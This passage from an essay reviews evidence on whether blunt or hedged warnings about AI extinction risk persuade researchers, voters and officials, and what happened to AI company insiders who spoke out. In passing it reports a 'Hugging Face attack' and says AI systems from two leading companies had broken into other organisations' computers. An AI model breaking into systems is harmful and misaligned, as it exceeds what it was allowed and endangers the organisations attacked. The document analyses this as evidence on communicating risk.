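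O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided this problem by asking an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 completed surveys from June and July 2024 and sorted the answers into categories. Only 3.4 per cent of answers named existential risk. They take this as evidence that extinction is too prominent in public debate.

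The two results sound contradictory, but the questions were very different.

| Question to AI researchers | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is extinction or something similar? (2023) | Half said 5% or more |
| What one thing most worries you? (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? (Field) | 77% agreed |
| Are catastrophic risks from AI generally overstated? (Field) | 43% agreed |

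The open question shows that few researchers worry most about extinction, but not that they consider it absurd. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day. Even the most common worry, malicious use, was at only 10.6 per cent. The answers about existential risk, alignment, advanced AI and human disempowerment add up to at most 10.4 per cent, since some may have fallen into more than one category.

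A cautious speaker could point out that, in the same results, 5.1 per cent of all answers named hype as the main worry, more than named existential risk. Among researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable, the figure was 10 per cent. People who worry most about hype may well hear "AI could kill everyone" as one more exaggeration of what the technology can do. Researchers who say it would then lose credibility with colleagues whom a legislator might consult. But nobody asked the respondents what they thought of researchers who give such warnings, and they answered two years before the Hugging Face attack.

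*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. Quoting that result to a legislator could be very persuasive but also badly misleading, because a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, and most people who hear the word after a remark about extinction will imagine something much worse.

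### Ranking messages for the public

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports the best-known ranking of AI warnings by members of the public. The Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, ran the study with two partner organisations. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the person most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different alternatives.

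This method, called maximum difference scaling, has an advantage over asking people to score messages one by one because it makes them choose between messages. With individual scores, some people rate everything highly, which makes it hard to tell the messages apart.

Jobs did best, followed by children. Weapons did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive themes, and existential risk had the lowest score. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This suggests that if the researcher in the legislator's office were speaking to voters, her remark about biological weapons would be only modestly more persuasive than one about extinction, and children or jobs would work better.

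But the ranking doesn't show that a message about extinction does harm, or that a message about jobs does good. People have to pick a worst message each time they pick a best one, so some messages must score low even if all 18 would make people more willing to act.

| Message | Petition signatures per 100 people, town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 30 | 9 |
| Children | 28 | 8 |
| Extinction | 15 | 3 |
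| No message at all | 10 | 10 |

The messages rank in the same order in both towns. In town A, the extinction message gains five signatures compared with saying nothing, while in town B even the jobs message loses one. A campaigner who knew only the ranking couldn't tell whether a message would gain or lose signatures. The Seismic study had no comparison group that saw no message, and it asked people which message would move them but didn't measure what they did.

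People can be poor judges of what will move them. In the foundation's own focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. So the winning theme might worry many people but lead few to call their legislators. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could change its score a lot. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that without it the theme's score would have risen to about zero.

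Poorly chosen sentences could have lowered existential risk's ranking in the same way. But extinction also came last in Social Change Lab's randomised trial in Britain, which used different texts, so the wording probably doesn't fully explain the result.

The Seismic researchers think that people avoid reminders of their own death, find it hard to imagine exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers outside their own experience, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. The explanation about death fits poorly with the focus groups' discussions of children, in which participants kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. The researchers treat the strong emotion around these cases as a reason to favour the theme of children. If people simply avoided thinking about death, these cases should have put them off too. The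 explanation about personal experience fits better, because a parent can easily picture the danger to a child.

Neither explanation gives a speaker much reason to hedge, because a hedged claim such as "AI might pose some risk to human survival" still reminds people of death and is still remote from their lives. If the researchers are right, someone who wants to mobilise the public would do better to talk about something other than extinction, or to find a way to make it feel less remote.

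### Before and after the Hugging Face attack

A set of focus groups in the summer of 2026 tried the second approach, partly by accident. Engagious, an American research company, tested speeches about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they were hearing at that moment. Engagious ran one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August.

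The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that a catastrophe no longer sounded like guesswork.

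This counts against Soares's advice to cite the heads of AI companies, because doing so may not persuade conservatives. Perhaps they suspect that the executives are promoting their products, although Engagious doesn't explain why the argument failed. The second round fits better with his claim that reports of AI systems misbehaving had done a lot to persuade officials.

The evidence is thin, though. Engagious gives no scores and doesn't say how many people took part. It also changed several things at once. In the second script, it added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, after which participants started mentioning *Terminator* and *2001*, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. Two more weeks of news could have helped too, even if few participants had followed the story. At least participants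 weren't agreeing with everything they heard, because they disbelieved many of the promises about health, food and the economy in an optimistic speech about AI.

The successful script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It moved on to the Hugging Face attack, then to the possibility that AI by itself could threaten humans, and ended with proposals for regulation. Engagious had expected that speakers would need to earn credibility by discussing present problems before raising catastrophic ones. That may be right, but every group heard the familiar problems first, so the company couldn't compare this order with any other. A speaker who follows the script isn't substituting familiar problems for the main danger, since she raises both, but she could lose her audience, or run out of time in a ten-minute meeting, before she reaches the main danger.

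In the first round, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they were worried about a future catastrophe. Defenders of caution can fairly conclude that people don't have to believe AI could cause human extinction to want it regulated. But all six measures were moderate, including government testing, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents, a switch for turning AI off in a crisis and tighter controls on chip exports. Nobody asked participants about the worldwide halt that Soares wants. People worried only about jobs would have less reason to accept a halt.

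Some of the conservative men worried that U.S. rules would not restrain China. Karnofsky fears that this kind of worry leads people to race, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk to about 180 people at Harvard University, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

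The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. People who had heard less about the subject changed their estimates more.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
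|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row is weak evidence because it covers only ten experts, two of whom lowered their estimates and none of whom raised them. If experts had the same 22 per cent chance of raising their estimates as the people just above them in the table, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that none of the ten did. People also described their own expertise after the talk, when an hour of argument may have changed their opinion of how much they knew.

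The listeners had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters who were given the same statement in a 2023 poll. The study also had no control group. A similar audience that heard an hour-long physics talk between the two surveys would probably not have shifted by six points, but some people may have felt that they ought to be more worried after hearing a talk about why they should be. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper, and Kestin chaired the discussion.

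Another 40 people answered only the first survey. Some may have left because they thought the talk was nonsense. Their estimates would have had to fall by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise among the 89. That seems unlikely, but the average rise across everyone could still be smaller than the rise among the 89.

The most useful result for the argument about caution is that only 6 of the 89 people came away less worried, even though Soares is about as blunt as anyone in the field. But they heard him answer objections for most of an hour, so bluntness may have worked only because the conversation was two-sided. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people trusted him or what they now thought of other safety researchers, so we don't know whether some listeners raised their estimates but still thought he was too sure of himself.

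Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a gain in clarity, but the newcomers could also have mistaken an hour of argument, mostly from one side, for knowledge of the field. Asking them to explain why AI might escape control would have helped distinguish these two possibilities.

### Where the results clash

Existential risk came last in the Seismic ranking, yet a talk mostly about it raised people's estimates of the risk at Harvard. The audiences explain some of this, since one was a cross-section of Americans and the other had chosen to attend a talk on extinction. The difference in what was measured probably explains more, because the Americans said what would make them act, while the Harvard audience said what they thought was likely. Someone can think that AI will probably kill everyone and still do nothing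 about it, particularly if they can't see what a petition would achieve. That would also explain why no mass movement followed in 2023 when 70 per cent of voters called preventing extinction a global priority.

The difference between agreeing and acting may explain another odd result. Inequality was one of the weaker themes in the Seismic ranking. But the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* compared American voters' agreement with a range of statements about AI, and one of the two most popular was that AI was working to install a rich and powerful elite. People may agree strongly with such a complaint without expecting anyone to fix it. The wording was also much angrier than in most survey questions, so tone may have mattered as well as topic.

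Cotra's work had a similarly mixed reception. Machine learning researchers put her essay second from bottom in 2022. Noah Wilson, an advocate of public education about AI risk, later gave people a three-minute explanation of superintelligence based on one of her examples, in which a child has to choose adults to run a business. In his pilot study, 52 per cent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The researchers said how much they liked the essay, while Wilson's readers said how far the explanation had changed their views, so the same person could have given both responses. The analogy may still suit newcomers better than experts, who might find it childish.

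Only a study that changes one of these things at a time can show which matters. The Harvard survey comes close to isolating the effect of audience, because everyone heard the same talk and answered the same question, and the views of people who already knew the subject shifted less. Field comes close to isolating the effect of the outcome measured. He asked the same researchers whether they found a passage convincing and whether their beliefs had changed. They preferred Russell's passage, but it didn't clearly change their beliefs more than the others did. Speakers who ask colleagues which draft they like best may therefore find the most popular draft but do no better than chance at finding the most persuasive one.

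Half of the researchers whom Gates interviewed reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but Field's readers hardly changed theirs. Differences in audience or outcome don't explain much of this gap, since both studies asked AI researchers about their beliefs. Some of it is probably due to the way Gates's team asked, because it's easier to tell an interviewer that the conversation affected you than to change your answer on a scale. The rest may come from the conversation itself. An interviewer can respond to the objection "surely they'd test it first" by asking what the test would look for and whether a clever system could pass it, whereas a reader with the same objection gets no reply. If so, the researcher with ten minutes in the legislator's office should probably make her case in three and spend the rest on his objections.

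## What happened to insiders who spoke

Someone who works for an AI company or sits on its board can lose a job, a lot of money or the trust of colleagues by speaking in public, whereas the people who answered these surveys risked nothing by giving an opinion. Several insiders have spoken publicly since 2023. Their cases are the most direct evidence of the possible consequences, but there are too few to show how common any outcome is.

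| When | Who spoke | Position | Still there when they spoke? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Senior researcher, Google | No, he had just resigned |
| October 2023 | Helen Toner | Board member, OpenAI | Yes |
| June 2024 | 13 signers of "Right to Warn" | Mostly OpenAI staff, past and present | Five of them |
| October 2025 | Joshua Achiam | Head of mission alignment, OpenAI | Yes |
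| July 2026 | 1,134 signers of "Pacing the Frontier" | Staff of AI companies | Yes |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Researcher, Anthropic | No, he announced his resignation in the same post |

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Hinton was 75 when he resigned from Google in the spring of 2023, and he had already won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He told the New York Times that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI, and that part of him regretted his life's work. In March he had not signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies until he had left.

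Loyalty to Google seems to have held Geoffrey Hinton back, since he didn't describe any order to keep quiet. On the day his New York Times interview appeared, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. He may have been close to retiring anyway, since he told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering lots of details.

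Speaking out did not visibly harm Geoffrey Hinton's standing. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. The committee honoured work he had done decades earlier, so the prize doesn't show that physicists agree with his warnings, but the committee evidently didn't think the warnings made him an embarrassment.

The idea also gained support. Within a month, Hinton and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. It's hard to say how much he contributed, because ChatGPT was six months old, GPT-4 had just come out and the pause letter had already put the subject in the news. A younger researcher can't learn much about her own risks from his case, because he didn't need another job and journalists would have wanted to interview him no matter what he said.

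### Helen Toner's paper

Toner had much more to lose by speaking, although she spoke far more cautiously. She worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and was one of OpenAI's six board members. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises believable. It discusses costly signals, which are actions with downsides that would deter someone who didn't mean what they said.

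"Decoding Intentions" used AI companies as one of its examples. It argued that OpenAI's long account of GPT-4's risks had been overshadowed by the earlier rush to release ChatGPT. It described Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor released something similar as a sign of restraint. The paper didn't mention extinction or call for anyone to stop.

According to the New York Times, Altman told Toner that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote to colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, but he returned within five days and Toner left the board.

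The paper was only one of several reasons for the conflict. The directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI blamed a breakdown of trust. So Toner probably didn't lose her seat because of the paper alone. Her case still shows that mild wording may not protect someone in a sensitive role. A professor without a seat on the board could have published the same paper and expected little more than a complaint.

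Toner kept her career in research and still criticises OpenAI. In October 2025 she wrote that some of the company's work was great but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). She could say this more freely once she no longer had any responsibility for OpenAI. Most people who heard of the paper probably heard about the quarrel and never learned its argument about costly signals.

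### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. For many departing staff, these shares were worth more than everything else they owned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Altman replied to the Vox report that he was embarrassed by the clause, had not known about it and had never used it to take anyone's shares. Within days OpenAI released former employees from the promise and told them they would keep their shares. Kokotajlo didn't suffer the loss he had accepted, but nobody knew that when he refused, so the outcome alone understates the risk he took.

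The "Right to Warn" letter followed on 4 June, signed by 13 people, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The signers' main grievance was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details, but readers could hardly tell from the letter whether OpenAI was dangerous.

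They wanted companies to set up an anonymous reporting process, promise not to retaliate, and allow a "culture of open criticism" as long as nobody revealed trade secrets, according to the New York Post (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company was proud of its safety record.

Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee of any company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He still worked at Google when he signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later, in 2026. Daniel Ziegler signed the first letter after leaving OpenAI, and a Daniel M. Ziegler of Anthropic also signed "Pacing the Frontier". They are presumably the same person, and if so, signing the first letter didn't stop a leading company from employing him. Companies compete for researchers, and a rival may not mind that a candidate has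 criticised OpenAI.

Kokotajlo went on to run the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that published *AI 2027*, the scenario that Vice-President Vance read. His past as an insider probably helped it find readers, and he would have struggled to write so openly about the dangers if he had signed the agreement.

### Joshua Achiam criticises the subpoenas

Achiam criticised OpenAI in October 2025 while he was its head of mission alignment. His team promoted the company's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone.

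That month Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for Encode, a three-person non-profit, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his door at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Elon Musk was suing the company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. OpenAI's lawyers demanded records of any dealings Calvin and Encode had with Musk, and all their documents about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had received a similar demand. Calvin thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit to frighten its critics.

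Achiam responded in public the same day. He wrote that he was speaking in a personal capacity and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", and added, "this doesn't seem great." His criticism was mild. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but argued that the company could fight him without becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", as Goldman quotes him. His worry is better evidence than anything he said about the subpoenas, because it shows that a senior employee thought even a polite objection might end his career.

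OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas and said the company wanted to know who was funding Encode. When people pointed to the demand about SB 53, he called it standard language that lawyers on each side expect to narrow through negotiation. He also said staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation, and gave the example that OpenAI had told employees they could sign a petition for the earlier bill SB 1047. Achiam had gone further than that by objecting to the company's conduct in a lawsuit. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Kwon's replies.

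Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded Achiam's mission alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. He became "chief futurist", as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. By mid-August he had left the company.

The evidence that this sequence was punishment is poor. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists him with several other people who had left OpenAI's safety and ethics work, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. If many of his colleagues left without having criticised the subpoenas, his departure is roughly what one would expect even without the criticism. He also kept a senior title for months after the criticism, though managers who wanted to sideline someone quietly might well give him a senior title and no team.

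His criticism had no visible effect on the subpoenas. Governor Newsom had already signed SB 53, Calvin had already refused to hand over his documents, and Kwon said the period for demanding documents in the lawsuit was over. The criticism may have had an effect inside OpenAI, where, a former employee guessed, almost nobody knew about the subpoenas.

Calvin had received the subpoena in August but said little until the bill became law, because he didn't want the news to be about a fight between Encode and OpenAI. This is a good example of caution that sacrifices very little honesty, because his silence lasted only a couple of months, served the bill he was working for, and could end whenever he chose.

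### Signing together

The statement "Pacing the Frontier" gave insiders a safer way to speak. It had 1,134 signatories when it was published on 28 July 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

Signing in a large group is safer partly because each signer is less likely to be punished. Suppose a company would dismiss or sideline five employees over a statement. If only five sign, all of them are punished. If 330 sign, the number of OpenAI employees on the list that day, each has a 1.5 per cent chance of being one of the five. A large group should also reduce the number punished, because a company that punished its chief scientist along with hundreds of researchers would damage itself more than the statement could.

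People still have to get from no signatures to 330. Ten colleagues might all agree with a statement but differ in how many others must sign before they will. One will sign alone, another will sign once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. If they sign publicly one after another, all ten sign. If the first colleague is on holiday, nobody signs, even though the other nine still agree with the statement. Organisers can avoid this by collecting names privately and publishing them all at once. Word that the letter was circulating got out before it was published, but the signers still went public together.

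Employees can also see from the list which of their colleagues share their concerns. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote in his comment on the statement that coordination becomes possible once everyone sees that everyone else wants to slow down too. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, gave a similar reason for signing. An engineer who has worried privately for years may assume she is unusual. When she finds her manager's name on the list, she learns she can raise the subject at work.

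The companies' support probably also mattered. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes a count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Employees signed most often at Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed. But Anthropic tends to attract people who worry about AI, so they might have signed just as often without him. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, attacked his rivals' talk of "doom" on the day the statement came out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Even so, 62 people at Meta signed, including its chief scientist. Some people will evidently sign a statement that the head of their company is unlikely to welcome,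 at least when a senior colleague has signed too.

Under a quarter of the 2026 signers withheld their names, compared with four of the five current employees who signed "Right to Warn" in 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 signers accused their employers of wrongdoing, whereas the 2026 signers asked the government for help with a problem their employers also acknowledged. The 2026 letter was safer to sign because it had more signers and criticised nobody.

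Signing as a group gave people that safety, but it made their message vague. The Decoder observed that the signers disagreed with one another. Micah Carroll of OpenAI commented that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Achiam also signed, and wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". Only 70 of the 1,134 signers added a public comment. The others may have had nothing to add, but commenting also makes a person stand out from the group, which removes some of the protection.

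Soares called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it still played down the danger. He criticised the opening, in which the signers say AI could help create a much better future but that this is not guaranteed. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the commute. thezvi also wanted a stronger opening, but defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many important signatures.

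That defence is plausible, but the 2023 statement makes it less certain. The heads of three AI companies signed a sentence containing the word "extinction", so frank language about the danger doesn't always drive away prominent people. That sentence asked only that the world treat the risk as a priority, whereas the 2026 signers wanted something a government could do. Perhaps prominent people will accept a frightening claim or a definite request, but fewer will accept both at once.

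Careful wording didn't prevent suspicion, because critics were reacting to who had signed. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies could just stop, and others suspected them of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. Some politicians, including the sponsors of the three state laws on AI safety, were more receptive. But in their September statement on the New York State Assembly website, they described the recent behaviour of AI systems as a "warning shot", so the Hugging Face attack may have persuaded them more than the signatures did.

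### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon's name was on the same list. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned from Anthropic and was much blunter in his own words. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had no public following to speak of, and a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*

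He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers softened their wording in the press "to sound sensible" but told him in private that they were afraid. This is one person's account and he named nobody, but if he is right, hedging is common near the top of these companies, and outsiders who rely on interviews underestimate how worried the speakers are.

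Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there, supported part of this the next day, replying that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, but he thought the risk from present models was low. His reply was both blunt and careful, because he named the outcome, gave a number, said which systems he meant and credited Anthropic with trying its best.

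Coxon's own claim was less exact. In the same thread he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the people building AI believe it could kill us. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared that competition would lead it to cut corners. His complaint that neither company was acting responsibly was therefore about taking part in the race at all. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explained that Coxon had called the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure it was under, not fake.

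Few of the people who saw the post will have read that explanation. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) carried a report that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. The headline said he had spent three years at Anthropic, but he had spent four months there and most of the three years at OpenAI. The retelling preserved his central warning well, probably because it was short, but it misstated his career and lost the limits of his accusation.

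Coxon had first taken his concerns to his managers. He considered moving to safety work, but decided that doing so would still make him complicit in the race. Anthropic's employees had to stay for six months to keep any of their shares, and he left after four, so he lost all of his. In November the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Giving up shares is a costly signal of the kind Toner and her co-authors described. People often dismiss company warnings as a way to make the product sound powerful, but someone who no longer owns any of the company gains nothing from that. Coxon made this argument to Mills, but he still held shares in OpenAI, which weakened it, and critics noticed. At Stanford University in November, he called the shares "blood money" but said he was keeping them because "I like money, bro." People ridiculed him online, and a few days later he promised to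 give the full value to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports.

People ridiculed Coxon about his money and did not address whether AI could kill everyone. A prominent speaker can lose trust through a careless remark on a side issue even when the main message is going well, as the ControlAI writer warned. Coxon had become prominent overnight and had little practice.

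When he left OpenAI in May 2026, he was also able to keep those shares and still criticise the company, partly because OpenAI had changed its exit agreements in 2024. Under the old agreements, he might have had to choose between his shares and his right to call the company reckless.

The idea got a good deal of attention from politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though he had already called for stronger rules. The speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, where Kokotajlo was also due to appear. By then Coxon, like evhub in the argument over honesty, was blunt about the danger but tentative about the remedy. News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) quotes him as saying that "maybe" some kind of slowdown was needed at the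 frontier.

Coxon's blunt post that summer reached an enormous audience, while his signature on a careful statement attracted no attention. But the post was news partly because he had resigned and given up shares, and because AI systems from both of his employers had recently broken into other organisations' computers. If he had posted the same words in 2022, they might have reached a few hundred people.

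Speaking out has been hard on him personally. More than two months later he told AFP that he felt "fine" and was more frightened by the state of the world than by the turbulence in his own life, but its reporter thought the attention had taken a toll. He hopes to work for a non-profit and has not said he wants another job at a leading AI company, so his example offers little reassurance to someone who does.

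### The people who kept quiet

None of these speakers seems to have been ruined. That is weaker evidence that speaking out is safe than it sounds, because people who expected to be ruined had a good reason to stay quiet.

Suppose that 100 employees of a company are worried about its products. Sixty stay silent because they know their managers would punish them for speaking. The other forty speak, and two are unexpectedly punished. Outsiders see that 5 per cent of speakers were punished, but the figure would have been 62 per cent if all 100 had spoken. The example assumes that employees can predict how their managers will react. The more accurately they can do so, the more the visible cases understate the risk of speaking.

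A collection of famous cases may make speaking look more dangerous than it usually is, because reporters write about people who resign dramatically or receive subpoenas. They ignore the researcher who mentions extinction at a conference and then goes back to work as usual.

Surveys could show which error is larger, but nobody appears to have published one that asks AI company staff what they hold back in public and why. The nearest thing is the anonymous part of the "Pacing the Frontier" list, which covers only people willing to sign something. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff did not sign. Some must have disagreed, some never got round to it and some were afraid, but outsiders can't tell how many were in each group.

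A survey would need to protect people who fear their employer might see their answers. One method is to give half the participants four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same list with a fifth statement, "I have kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared for my job." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 per cent of staff have kept quiet for that reason, and no individual has admitted to anything. The researchers would need several hundred people in each group for a useful estimate, and would have to recruit them without the companies' help.

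### What the law protects

"Right to Warn" argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers it warned of were not illegal. California partly addressed this gap in September 2025 with SB 53, the bill involved in the subpoena dispute. It forbids frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

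The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues who can deal with the problem. It doesn't cover posts on X or newspaper interviews.

It would have done little for most of the people in these cases. Toner was a director, not an employee. Achiam was objecting to subpoenas, which don't meet the threshold of endangering 50 lives. Coxon worked on pretraining and made his warning publicly. The anonymous OpenAI employees of 2024 might have benefited if they worked on safety and had taken their concerns to the attorney general, but they also wanted to be able to speak to the public.

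One bill that New York City's council has been considering would give whistleblowers a share of any fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation, according to *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI* (Cattan and Nahmias, 2026). The money could help replace the equity an employee gives up by leaving, and might encourage people to come forward with documents. The bill would not help an employee who thinks her company's product may kill everyone but has no violation to report. She would still have to rely on her employer's tolerance or find enough colleagues to speak out with her.

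## What happened when organisations and campaigns were blunt or cautious

While an employee who speaks out risks their job, an organisation that chooses its words badly may fail to get a bill passed or lose a parliament's attention. Organisations also leave better records, because they publish their demands and anyone can count who signed. But each campaign happened only once, with one set of words, so supporters and critics of caution can usually each explain the result in a way that fits their view.

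### The letters of 2023

The open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies announced a pause. Amodei, who ran one of the companies that would have had to stop, later objected that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from. That objection would apply just as well to a politer letter, so the lack of a pause doesn't show that the request was too extreme.

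The one-sentence statement in May asked for much less, saying only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of Americans agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. In that sample 31.2 per cent disagreed. The researchers sorted their reasons into categories, and some people gave more than one.

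| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Less than 1 per cent of the whole sample said that extinction sounds like science fiction, a reaction campaigners often worry about. Others may have thought so but written only that extinction wouldn't happen.

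Many of those who named other priorities objected to the statement's comparison of AI with risks such as nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Some of them might have accepted a statement about AI alone, so part of the opposition may come from the comparison rather than the word "extinction". But Rethink Priorities points out that mentioning nuclear war may stop readers from thinking the statement is about something like job losses.

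The people who said "not yet" are a harder problem for both camps. One remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that everyone was still here 39 years later. This is a real example of the false-alarm effect, since the person judged the new warning by their own earlier one. Adding "might" to the new warning wouldn't have helped. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparations have to start well in advance, which a speaker can do without claiming the danger is close.

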